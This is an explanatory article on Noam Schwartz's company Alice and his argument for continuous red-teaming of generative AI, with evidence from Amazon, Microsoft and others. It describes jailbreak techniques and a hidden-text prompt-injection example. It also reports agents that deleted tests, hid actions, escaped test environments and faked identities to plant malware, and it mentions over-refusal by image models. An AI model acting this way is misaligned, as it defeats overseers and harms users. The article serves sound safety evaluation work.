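# Noam Schwartz's case for red-teaming generative AI products before and after launch

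## Who is Noam Schwartz, and how did his company come to test AI models?

Noam Schwartz is the co-founder and chief executive of Alice, a company that AI developers hire to attack their models and report how they fail. The company was called ActiveFence until January 2026 and spent its early years tracking fraudsters, extremists and child abusers on social platforms. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, and increasingly acts on its user's behalf. Schwartz argues that anyone who launches a product built on generative AI should have testers try to break the product before launch and keep trying afterwards. He also thinks those testers need to know how real abusers behave.

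### From military intelligence to ActiveFence

Noam Schwartz began his career as an intelligence officer in the Israeli military, working in research and counter-terrorism, and holds a law degree and an MBA from Bar-Ilan University, according to ActiveFence's *Noam Schwartz*, the author page on the company's old site. He later founded and ran Tapdog, which The Org's *Noam Schwartz* describes as a competitive intelligence platform, meaning a tool for tracking what rival businesses are doing. SimilarWeb, which estimates website traffic, bought Tapdog, and Schwartz became SimilarWeb's vice president for business and corporate development. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Noam Schwartz* gives nearly the same biography as ActiveFence's page, so both versions presumably come from ActiveFence.

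In 2018 Schwartz founded ActiveFence with Iftach Orr, Alon Porat and Eyal Dykan. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* lists Orr as chief technology officer and Dykan as president; Porat looks after customers. The company's customers were trust and safety teams, which work to keep an online service's users from harming one another, for example by taking down a fake investment advert or banning an adult who has been messaging children.

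ActiveFence offered these teams threat intelligence, meaning evidence about the identity, aims and methods of threat actors, the people or groups that set out to abuse a system. For example, an analyst who learns from a closed chat group that extremists have adopted an innocent-looking phrase as a code can warn a platform before the phrase spreads there. Grove Ventures, one of the company's investors, similarly wrote in *ActiveFence CEO Interviews at Unicorn Forum* that ActiveFence studied bad actors' conversations as they happened and looked for dog whistles and context that a keyword search would miss. Abusers changed their methods whenever a platform caught on, so ActiveFence had to keep following the changes.

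ActiveFence made its public debut in July 2021, when it announced $100 million in funding, according to headlines collected on CTech's *ActiveFence* page.

### The turn to AI models

Schwartz says the first AI developer to hire his company was Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* reports that he told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist the work began in 2022, before ChatGPT reached the mainstream, and convinced the company that its data mattered to model safety. Globes dates that realisation some months later than Schwartz does, after ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022.

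Developers wanted a service called red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find failures before hostile users do. The name comes from war games, in which a "red" team plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses in its own side's plans. Computer security borrowed the practice, and companies now routinely pay specialists to break into their networks and explain how they got in. Red-teamers attack an AI model mostly by writing to it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and challenged them to get a model protected by safeguards to answer all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the challenge.

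Those testers were looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, for example, a user might ask again on behalf of a character in a novel, or split the question into small steps that each look harmless. Rephrasing and splitting both still work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026), which cites the International AI Safety Report 2026.

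Prompt injection differs in that the user may be the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, that divert the model from the user's task. For example, a person asks an AI assistant to summarise a page that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the person's emails to a stranger.

Developers and their customers also put guardrails around a finished model. These filters check inputs and outputs and block those that break a policy. If a bank's chatbot starts to write out another customer's account number, the guardrail stops the reply before it reaches the screen. Alice sells guardrails as well as red-teaming, and its *AI Security Reference* advertises filtering of both inputs and outputs with a delay of under 150 milliseconds.

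Criminals had started using AI to write phishing messages and run frauds on a larger scale, and model developers needed a systematic way to find out how people might misuse their products. ActiveFence, a threat intelligence firm, already had years of records of what such people did, which helps explain why it thought it could test AI models. The company's history does not show whether those records make for better tests.

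ActiveFence kept expanding its content moderation business in the year after ChatGPT appeared, while AI developers were already among its customers. It announced a free moderation platform in June 2023, and in September it completed its big acquisition of that period, Spectrum Labs, which made AI tools for detecting toxic behaviour online. Schwartz confirmed that ActiveFence paid mainly in cash, according to a TechCrunch story excerpted in Startupim's *ActiveFence News*. He has five articles on the ActiveFence site, all from 2023, and one deals with generative AI. It presents a framework called AI Safety By Design and was published that May.

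In March 2025 ActiveFence laid off 22 people, about half of them in Israel. CTech's *Cyber startup ActiveFence cuts 7% of workforce* reported that the company said it was streamlining and still recruiting. The 7% figure implies a staff of a little over 300 before the cuts. The staff later grew to around 350 by the time of the renaming and about 400 in August 2026. CTech did not connect the layoffs with the company's move into AI, but the timing suggests a possible link, because ActiveFence published a long post about testing Amazon's models a day after the story ran.

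ActiveFence renamed itself Alice on 14 January 2026. Bar (2026) gave the company's official reasons in *Why We Became Alice*. AI models had learned from the malicious material that ActiveFence had spent years tracking, Bar wrote, and could now reproduce those harms in seconds for people with no skill. The old name suited an earlier internet, and the new one alludes to Lewis Carroll. In the Calcalist interview summarised in Grove Ventures' *Alice Rebrands From ActiveFence to Become Core Safety Layer for AI*, Schwartz said that large customers had asked for the technology, that revenue had started to shift, and that the company did not need to raise more funds.

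Seven months later, in August 2026, Alice raised $140 million, doubling its total funding to $280 million. Apax Digital led the round and took a seat on the board. The electronics maker Samsung and the cybersecurity company SentinelOne also invested.

In its funding announcement, Alice (2026) claimed more than 150 researchers, work with eight of the ten leading AI labs, close to $100 million in annual recurring revenue (roughly, what current subscriptions bring in over a year) and growth of more than 500% in its AI business over two years. The trade press repeated these figures, but no outside body has confirmed them, as The Next Web pointed out. The count of labs had been seven in January, and the announcement names three of the current eight. The figure for researchers is harder to read as a sign of growth, since Amazon's first report on its Nova models had already described ActiveFence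 as a team of over 150 experts, though the two numbers may cover different people.

Schwartz has a commercial interest in the view he argues. Alice sells both red-teaming before launch and monitoring afterwards, so it gains business as more developers accept that they need them. The developers whose products it tests also pay for the testing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer might argue that a model is safe to release, recommends that red-teamers hold no equity in the developer and have no large stake in the model's deployment, since people who profit from a launch have a reason to be lenient. A testing fee is not equity, and a red-teaming firm needs a reputation for finding faults. But ActiveFence advertised that it helps clients launch "confidently – and on time", and a vendor that hopes for the next contract has some reason to respect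 the schedule.

### The AI customers, and who confirms them

Alice, its investors and the press name six AI companies as customers or partners: Amazon, Cohere, Nvidia, Black Forest Labs, Anthropic and Google. Some of these relationships are much better documented than others.

In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), a technical report first issued in 2024, Amazon explains that fixed benchmarks show how a model handles users who openly state a bad intention, and that the company relies on red-teaming for users who disguise one. It hired ActiveFence to test areas including hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. ActiveFence wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories, some meant to draw out harmful content and others to manipulate the model's behaviour or extract sensitive information. Amazon used the results in developing the model.

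ActiveFence was one of several testers. Amazon gave biological risks to Deloitte, chemistry to a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, and radiological and nuclear risks to the firm Nemesys Insights. Amazon's own staff developed over 300 attack techniques and used an automated system to turn successful prompts into new ones. The entry on ActiveFence gives the number of prompts but not how many worked, so it shows that the job was real and large but not how much it uncovered.

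ActiveFence (2025) gave a more favourable account of its part in the Nova work than Amazon did. It called its role "pivotal" and claimed that clients such as Amazon and Cohere could now fix weaknesses within hours or days, instead of the six to eight weeks it once took. Amazon's section on red-teaming contains no such comparison. ActiveFence's post also shows what appears to be Amazon's chart of attack techniques. ActiveFence labels them as techniques used by Amazon and ActiveFence, but Amazon uses the chart to illustrate the work of its internal team.

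ActiveFence went on to test Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, before its public release. ActiveFence's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* describes a manual, blind evaluation across Amazon's eight categories of responsible AI, with other developers' models included for comparison. In its December 2025 report on the Nova 2 models, Amazon again named ActiveFence as an outside specialist, this time alongside the data company Innodata, and listed five more firms that checked the models' guardrails. This is decent evidence that Amazon is a repeat customer and that it spreads its testing across several firms.

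Schwartz says the work for Cohere, his company's earliest AI client, began in 2022, and a named Cohere employee vouches for the work but not the date. Alice's home page, *Secure, Safe, & Trustworthy AI*, quotes Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cohere's head of AI safety, crediting Alice with helping Cohere build a faster set of evaluations and release models "more quickly and safely". Alice chose to publish this customer endorsement, which includes no test results. Cohere's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that red-teaming may involve independent outsiders and gives two examples, the US standards agency NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Because these are only examples, ActiveFence's absence from the passage is little evidence that it didn't work for Cohere.

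Nvidia, the chipmaker, looks more like a partner than a client. Globes lists it with Anthropic and Google among the labs that Alice helps during training, but Alice's own announcement lists Cohere instead of Nvidia. Alice has described two technical projects with Nvidia in detail, neither of which required Nvidia to hire Alice to test a model. In one, Alice connected its filters to NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for controlling a model while it runs, so that developers who use the software can add Alice's checks. In the other, Alice and the Israeli developer AI21 gave Nvidia's openly available Nemotron model extra training to resist prompt injection.

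Grove Ventures lists Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the FLUX image generators, among Alice's customers and partners. The two companies worked together on image safety.

Alice says its researchers attack models for Anthropic and Google before release, using malicious prompts and tasks for agents (models that carry out multi-step jobs using software tools). Anthropic has written that it works with outside experts to find weak points in its usage policy, which is the kind of work Alice sells, but the passage does not mention Alice. Google is also a customer of Alice's older business, protecting the users of online platforms, so its name on a client list could refer to either service. Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which of the labs' models his company had tested, citing confidentiality.

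## Why does Schwartz want testing based on real abuse, both before and after launch?

Schwartz makes his case in short pieces: a 2023 article, conference talks, podcast interviews and quotations in press releases. Most of it appears in his statement for Alice's August 2026 funding announcement, which breaks down into four premises.

1. There are "infinite ways to break an AI". No developer can list every input that might make a model misbehave.
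2. "You can't defend against something you've never seen." A developer therefore has to collect attacks before building defences.
3. The people who abused social platforms now attack AI. Schwartz says his company learned how people abuse technology on the platforms first, and now on "the models those same people are probing".
4. Capabilities spread faster than defences. In his words, "we are very quickly democratizing capabilities before we've democratized the defenses."

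He concludes that developers should "stress test models and agents every day" and protect them with "defenses built from real attacks" (quoted in Globes). If developers need to have seen an attack to defend against it, and the old abusers have moved on to models, then developers should study records of real abuse. He wants testing to continue after launch because new attacks never stop coming and defences spread slowly. He was blunter in January in Alice's *The “Secret Sauce” Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026), where he said developers need to understand "the human malice" a model will face.

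There is some evidence that platform abusers have turned to generative models, though it comes from Schwartz's own company, ActiveFence. *Ensuring Generative AI Safety by Design* (2023) reports that the company's researchers watched closed forums for child abusers, where members wrote tutorials, shared phrases that got past AI platforms' safeguards, and tried their requests in other languages. In a poll of almost 3,000 people on one forum, 78% said they had used generative AI for abuse material or planned to, and the other 22% said they planned to try it. Since nobody said no, the poll probably attracted people who were already interested, so the percentages mean little. The tutorials are better evidence, because their writers were used to evading moderators and had started to evade AI safeguards too.

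The claim about defences is harder to settle. Alice cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that attackers still break well-defended models at a high rate. SiliconANGLE, citing the same report, adds that such attacks have become harder, so defences have improved. But Schwartz's claim is about who has the defences. A leading lab may protect its model well while a small firm building on that model has no defences of its own.

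### What has changed since 2023

Schwartz's AI Safety By Design article, which ActiveFence published in May 2023, was mainly about how the industry should govern itself. He thought a slowdown was unlikely and called local regulation "futile", so he proposed that developers agree on their own rules. Under his four-part framework, developers should keep corrupted or harmful material out of training data, guard against manipulative prompts, check a model's output as strictly as platforms check what users post, and have red-teamers attack the model. Red-teaming came last and got one paragraph. He called it "intelligence-led" but didn't say when it should happen or how often.

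Schwartz had already made part of his later argument in 2023. He expected AI safety to be "a continuous game of adaptation and improvement" because threat actors would keep finding new tactics, but he did not mention an archive of attacks. The copy now on the company's new site, Alice's *Generative AI Safety by Design Framework* (2023), keeps the original date but adds a sentence recommending guardrails and "continuous evaluation". That sentence is poor evidence of what Schwartz thought in 2023, because the older copy lacks it.

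By 2025 his company was comparing safety to a flywheel. ActiveFence's *Media, News & Awards* summarises a project with Nvidia on the principle that safety "isn't a one-time fix" and that each cycle of testing makes a system more stable. Schwartz was still interested in self-regulation, which the notes to the Mutual Connections podcast episode *Guarding the AI Frontier, in conversation with Noam Schwartz* list as a topic alongside his advice to executives on building in safety from day one.

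In 2026 he talked more about agents and about what testing before launch misses. At HumanX, an AI industry conference, he and a colleague presented a session sponsored by Alice. The topics HumanX listed for it included the limits of pre-deployment testing and why misuse evolves faster than models. In an interview there, WorkOS's *AI is both weapon and target* (2026), he called prompt injection the new SQL injection. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. According to Alice's summary of his comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he worried that agents are currently very easy to manipulate.

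Red-teaming moved from last on Schwartz's list of four to the centre of his argument, and he added a daily schedule for it. He also began presenting his company's records as what developers lack, while AI testing was a growing part of what the company sold.

### From an observed attack to a test

Alice's products follow the argument closely, as they all draw on Rabbit Hole, the company's proprietary collection of real harmful content and attack methods. Alice says the collection contains billions of examples in more than 120 languages. The company began building it for its trust and safety customers, years before it tested AI models.

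Suppose an analyst finds fraudsters in a closed chat group sharing a trick for getting refunds from online shops. The fraudsters paste a fake note from a manager, approving the refund, into the customer service chat. The analyst adds the trick to Rabbit Hole, and Alice's testers turn it into prompts and tasks for a retailer that is about to launch an AI refund agent. They might write the note in Portuguese, spread the request over ten messages, or hide the note in a photo of a receipt. Alice sells this stage as WonderBuild, which covers text, images, audio, video and long exchanges with agents.

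If the agent pays out, somebody has to fix the flaw. The model's developer can retrain the model on examples of the trick, or the retailer can change its policy, for instance by requiring the agent to ask staff before refunding more than $50. Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building software, planned to use Alice's findings to strengthen safeguards and refine its product policies, according to Ynetnews' *Alice, Lovable partner to test AI coding systems for security flaws*.

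After launch, the retailer can put WonderFence, Alice's guardrail, between the agent and its customers. Alice advertises WonderFence in more than 20 languages and WonderBuild in more than 120. Testers could find that the refund trick works in a language the guardrail doesn't cover, and the retailer would have to fix the agent itself. This gap may matter because the abusers ActiveFence watched in 2023 were already switching languages to get past safeguards.

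WonderCheck repeats the tests on the live system, on a schedule or on demand, to catch drift, which is unintended change in a model's behaviour over time. Drift can come from a model update, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job), edited instructions or users doing new things. The refund agent might refuse the manager's note in March but accept it in June because the developer updated the underlying model in May. WonderCheck also tests whether the guardrail still works.

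Alice then uses what it learns from the live system to create new tests and improve its guardrails. Eric Levine of the investor Apax Digital called this a loop that gets stronger with every observed attack and every new customer. Ynetnews' *Israeli-founded Alice raises $140M to stop AI from going rogue* gives a similar account, also from the company and its investors. Because Rabbit Hole is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how many of the tests come from recorded abuse and how many Alice's staff or software invented.

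### What a clean test result leaves open

Simple probability helps explain why Schwartz wants developers to keep testing after launch. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 prompts, chosen at random from the attacks it will face, and the model handles all of them safely. If the model fails on any given attack with probability p, the chance that it passes all 1,000 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. So the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%, but they can't rule out a rate that high.

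If the rate is 0.3% and an attacker makes 1,000 independent tries, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. So a model can pass a respectable test and still fail against one persistent person with a script. The true rate may be much lower, but even a low rate is less reassuring when many people attack. If the rate were one failure in 10,000, the testers would get a clean result about 90% of the time, but attackers making 10,000 tries between them would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

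A developer could respond by testing more before launch, but lowering the limit to 0.003% would take about 100,000 clean tests. Monitoring the product after launch lets the developer see what hostile users try and fix a weakness after the first successful attack instead of the fiftieth. The developer also has reason to repeat the tests, because the 0.3% limit applies to one version of the model and one mix of attacks, and both change.

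The limit also holds only for attacks like the ones in the sample. A developer who tests a thousand typed English prompts learns almost nothing about instructions hidden in an image. This affects Alice's own method, because Rabbit Hole isn't a random sample of future attacks. It contains attacks that somebody noticed, so it probably has too many old and clumsy ones. Good red-teamers hunt for weak spots instead of picking prompts at random, so a clean result from them is more reassuring, but nobody can attach a percentage to it. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, which real ones aren't, so it underestimates an attacker who learns from each refusal and overestimates one who keeps repeating a failed idea.

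### Can an archive prepare anyone for new attacks?

Schwartz's first two premises are in tension. If there are infinitely many ways to break a model, and nobody can defend against an attack they haven't seen, then even billions of recorded examples leave infinitely many attacks with no defence.

The natural reply is that abusers vary much less than attacks do. They mostly want the things they have always wanted, such as money or access to children, and they copy methods that worked for someone else, as the forum tutorials show. If most attackers use the same tricks, an archive can cover a large share of actual attempts even if it covers only a tiny share of possible ones. Bar went further when the company changed its name, writing that Rabbit Hole helps it recognise harmful patterns "even when they appear in entirely new forms". But Bar also wrote that harm online "rarely looks the same twice".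 Both statements can be true if abusers change the wording but keep the method. The reply is weaker for the inventive attackers who write the tutorials others copy.

"Never seen" is also too strong if Schwartz means it literally. If Alice can recognise new forms of an old attack, it can defend against something it has never seen. Some defences don't depend on recognising the attack. An assistant without permission to send email can't forward anyone's inbox, whatever instruction an attacker hides in a web page. Alice's head of information security, Guy Stern, recommends "human approval retained for state-changing actions" in CTech's *Staying current is most of the job*, meaning that a person signs off before an agent alters anything, such as a file or a bank balance. However, people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Limiting the number of tries also helps. In the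 illustration above, if the service closes an attacker's account after ten attempts, the chance of success falls from 95% to about 3%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

General defences are especially useful against prompt injection, which is harder to prevent than SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, whom the software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, argue that language models have no equivalent. A model processes everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no mechanism marks some tokens as more privileged than others. A developer can put markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can write the same markers. If Schneier and Raghavan are right, developers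 do need to keep testing for prompt injection, as Schwartz says. They should also limit what an agent can do, which doesn't require an archive.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Knowledge of human abusers is less useful when the failure starts in the model. For example, an agent whose job is to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. The research organisation METR has catalogued dozens of incidents in which agents went beyond the scope people had given them, and in some the agent tried to hide what it had done. Alice mentions METR's catalogue in its funding announcement and gives agents tasks designed to bring out "unpredictable behavior". But the company's years of tracking fraud and extremism give it no obvious advantage with this kind of failure.

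In mid-2026, agents built by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta left their testing environments and reached outside organisations. One faked identities to plant malware during safety evaluations, The Next Web reported. Several escapes happened during evaluations run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Fifteen US states demanded records of one incident, and OpenAI rewrote its safety rules afterwards.

Schwartz told Bloomberg that the incidents were examples of human error and inadequate guardrails, not machine autonomy. His company sells guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. He didn't expect "models running around and hacking people anytime soon", but he wanted the industry to take the incidents seriously. Some cybersecurity experts also blamed the developers' sloppy safeguards for letting models break out of isolated test spaces.

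Shlomo Kramer, founder of the security company Cato Networks, put more weight on what the agents did. Writing in Fortune (2026) about a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, he argued that an agent with a specific goal can get around the barriers people set up to restrict it. Kramer, too, sells security and wants guardrails.

Schwartz and Kramer can both be right. Engineers who leave a gap in a test environment have made a mistake, which explains how an agent could get out but not why it used the gap, or why one agent invented identities. Better containment would probably have prevented some of the incidents, as Schwartz implies. But an agent that picks its own way round a barrier to reach a goal has some autonomy, even if people set the goal and built the barrier badly. Records of how fraudsters behave would have been little help in predicting that, though strict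 limits on what the agents could reach might have contained it.

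## What has this kind of testing found, and does independent evidence support it?

Alice has published much more about its methods than about its results, and its accounts of client work have the same gap as Amazon's report on Nova.

### Results for clients

Black Forest Labs, the company of about 50 people behind the FLUX image generators, had already run its own safety evaluations when it asked Alice to look for weaknesses they had missed. According to Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026), Alice's specialists wrote hundreds of prompts by hand and tried them on FLUX in short rounds before major releases. They concentrated on child safety, deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people) and non-consensual intimate images (sexual pictures of people who never agreed to them). They tested FLUX both on creating pictures from written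 descriptions and on altering pictures that users upload. Uploads are a particular worry because an abuser can start from a photo of the victim.

Malicious prompts could get early versions of FLUX to produce all these kinds of sexual and deepfake images. This was expected, because those versions hadn't yet had their safety training. Black Forest Labs used the findings to retrain the model and improve how it enforces its policies. Alice reports that FLUX became safer and kept its creative quality.

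But Alice gives no failure rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much it reduced unsafe images. The two companies could probably work this out, since Alice stored every output to compare rounds of testing. If the testers wrote harder prompts for each round, though, an improved model could look worse, and if they reused old prompts, the model might pass because it had been trained on them. The usual solution is to keep some prompts out of the training and test both versions on them. Black Forest Labs' head of responsible development supplied a quotation for Alice's page, but it praises the partnership and doesn't mention any change in FLUX.

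There is less to report from Lovable because Ynetnews covered that partnership when it was announced. Alice planned to test Lovable's systems with ambiguous instructions, indirect prompts and harmful requests hidden in otherwise legitimate work. Users had created more than 25 million projects on Lovable in its first year, so a weakness in its software-building tool could affect many websites. Cohere's endorsement of Alice also includes no figures.

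The client work is decent evidence that Alice finds problems developers want to fix. It doesn't show how much safer the products became, or whether a cheaper tester would have found the same problems.

### ViSAFE Bench and the trouble with refusal rates

In November 2026, Alice released ViSAFE Bench, for which it tested 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts. Alice reports that half the outputs were unsafe and that "high refusal rates hid unsafe images".

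A model that refuses many prompts can seem cautious even if most of the images it produces are unsafe. Suppose a model receives 100 adversarial prompts, refuses 60, and draws a picture for each of the other 40, and 30 of those pictures are unsafe. Its refusal rate is 60%, but 75% of its pictures are unsafe, and 30% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture.

Now suppose a second model refuses only 20 prompts but often responds to the rest with something harmless, such as a fully clothed person when the user wanted a nude. If 16 of its 80 pictures are unsafe, it fails on 20% of pictures and 16% of prompts. It is safer than the first model by both measures even though it refuses a third as often, so a buyer who compared only refusal rates would choose the less safe model.

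Alice's "half of all outputs" could mean half of the images or half of the prompts. The remark about refusals makes most sense if Alice counted only images, in which case fewer than half of the prompts produced an unsafe image. If Alice also counted refusals as outputs, half of all prompts produced an unsafe image, which would be considerably worse.

A tester can also raise the failure rate by choosing prompts that have already worked on similar models. OpenAI tested two GPT-Image-2.5 models with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and it warns in its report that the results are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". The same applies to ViSAFE Bench, so Alice's result doesn't mean that about half the pictures people ordinarily make with these generators are unsafe.

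OpenAI also counts harmless pictures separately from unsafe ones that its safeguards blocked. This distinction is useful because a model that draws unsafe pictures behind a good filter becomes dangerous if the filter fails. The reported rate of unsafe pictures also depends on who judges them, since a stricter judge would call more of the same pictures unsafe. The choice of judge matters because Alice has a commercial interest in a high figure.

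Still, Alice's figure is believable. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) included two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, and found them brittle when prompts were adversarial or ambiguous. Their safe rates on the T2ISafety benchmark were 52% and 40%, according to the study's project page, *A Safety Report*. The prompts differed from Alice's and two models are a small sample, so the results may be close to Alice's half partly by luck.

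A model can also refuse too much. *OVERT* (2025) tested several leading image models on both harmless and harmful prompts and found that unnecessary refusals were widespread. The researchers tried rewriting the prompts to avoid such refusals, but this often changed what the user had asked for.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to account for both kinds of mistake in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. The company explains in *Toward a safer future* (2026) that a model that refused everything would rank first if only refusals counted. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. It uses four public evaluations and one that Artificial Analysis developed to test whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis tests commercial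 models through their developers' own services but runs downloadable models without safety filters, since a motivated abuser could do the same.

The index does little to check Alice's image work, because Artificial Analysis has left non-consensual sexual imagery for a future version, along with areas such as bias and manipulation where the right response is a matter of judgement. The index is also not entirely independent of Alice, one of the two dozen organisations that supported the risk taxonomy launched with it.

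### Testing again after launch

Better evidence for repeated testing comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute that doesn't sell AI testing. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated disinformation tests they had run on six image generators in the spring. By October only one company had made real safety improvements, so a buyer couldn't have assumed that the others would improve with time.

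Testing the official version of a model may not be enough either. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Models, Open Risks* that most studies of image jailbreaks are done in the laboratory and cover only a few well-known models. When a developer lets people download a model, users can alter it and share the altered copies. A good test result for the original doesn't show that a popular copy has kept its safety training.

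### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

The most detailed outside account of red-teaming comes from Microsoft, which tests its products with its own staff. Its AI red team, founded in 2018, had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from this work and illustrate them with five cases.

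The team starts by asking what harm a product could do, then works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. The same underlying model might be used to help write stories or to summarise patients' records, but a mistake in a patient's summary could hurt somebody. For each operation, the testers describe the system, the person they are imitating, the methods used, the weakness and the resulting harm. They report what they find, and the product's team fixes it.

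Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The sophisticated ones use calculations on a model's internal workings to find an input that will make it fail. These calculations take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial developers don't give. In one of Microsoft's operations, a model that usually refused typed illegal requests often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture. Other attacks combined several small weaknesses in the software around a model, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

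Bullwinkel and colleagues agree with Schwartz that the work is never finished. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, because a repair can introduce a new weakness. They aim to make an attack require more resources than it is worth to the attacker, which is a more achievable goal than making a model unbreakable.

Microsoft's team also uses automation more than Schwartz's emphasis on human malice might suggest. The company had too many products to test by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of prompts, runs attacks and scores the replies. Automation also lets the team repeat a prompt many times, which is useful because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. People still choose which risks to examine, and the team brings in specialists to judge answers about subjects such as medicine.

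Alice offers testing in more than 120 languages, which is more useful if safety training in one language doesn't carry over to others. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those languages are all widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say less common ones still need testing. If refusals are weaker in those languages, Alice's coverage would be worth paying for.

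Some of the failures Microsoft tests for involve no abuser. Its testers have played users in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative, to see whether a chatbot makes things worse. They also asked an image generator for a secretary and a boss without specifying either's gender, repeated each prompt 50 times and recorded whom it drew. Schwartz's case for studying malice does not cover this kind of failure, and an archive of abuse would help little with either test because nobody is trying to cause the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when someone has worked to get it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

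Microsoft's account has the same weakness as Alice's. Microsoft is reporting on its own work, and it describes how its team broke products but gives no overall failure rates before and after the repairs. The account is good evidence that red-teaming finds serious problems across many products, but weaker evidence of how much the testing reduces harm.

### Are models getting harder to break?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers still break well-defended models at a high rate, but also that attacks have become harder. These findings are compatible, though Alice cites the report for the first and SiliconANGLE cites it for the second.

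The security company Aikido reproduces a chart from the report on prompt injection against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. According to Aikido, attackers' success rate fell over the period but stayed relatively high, and attacks on many of the models succeeded after relatively few attempts. An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that success rates had been declining but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

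Both can be true. If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, the chance on each try is about 6.7%. If a developer halves that to about 3.3%, the attacker's chance over ten tries falls only to about 29%. The developer could fairly say that attacks had become twice as hard, and Alice could fairly say that a persistent attacker still gets through more than a quarter of the time.

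According to Alice, the report also claims that new attack techniques are emerging faster than defences can counter them. That is harder to reconcile with the falling success rates, at least for prompt injection, because one would expect the rates to rise if attackers were gaining an advantage.

Two later works also find that defences have improved but attackers still get through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that human experts and attack software can both consistently get round the safeguards of leading models, though developers have made this significantly harder. It cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

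*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts in the family of attacks it handled worst. The model still produced more than a thousand harmful outputs, and Fable 5 produced several hundred, each confirmed by at least four of five AI judges. Successful attacks worked within the first step or two. Fable 5.1 produced about twice as many harmful outputs as Fable 5, although the researchers tried only half as many families of attack on it. Developers therefore can't assume that a new version is as safe as the last, which is a good reason to repeat the tests after every update.

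The International AI Safety Report 2026 supports Schwartz on this point too. It found that evaluations before deployment don't always predict how a system will behave in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

### Does real abuse make for better tests?

Many people who have never worked with Schwartz agree that developers should keep attacking their own products. His more distinctive claim is that the attacks should be based on records of real abuse, such as Alice's Rabbit Hole collection.

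Research on real attackers gives Schwartz some support. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had got past an AI system for detecting phishing (imitating a trusted site to steal passwords). In 100 suspicious examples, the attackers had relied on simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the machine-optimised ones that get so much attention from researchers. ActiveFence spent years reading those forums, and a tester who reads them will know what many attackers are likely to try.

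However, if most attackers use simple methods, a competent tester may think of the same methods without an archive. Microsoft's team imitates scammers and other abusers, and where possible describes their techniques using public catalogues maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Alice would need to show that its private records add to what testers can already get for free. They might add most in areas such as child abuse, where forums are closed and outsiders can't easily learn what abusers are doing.

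An archive is less useful for testing new capabilities. Microsoft's team wanted to know whether a persuasive model could run a scam by itself, so it connected one to software that let it listen and speak. The testers could have used old fraud records to guess what the model might say to a victim, but not to judge how convincing it would be.

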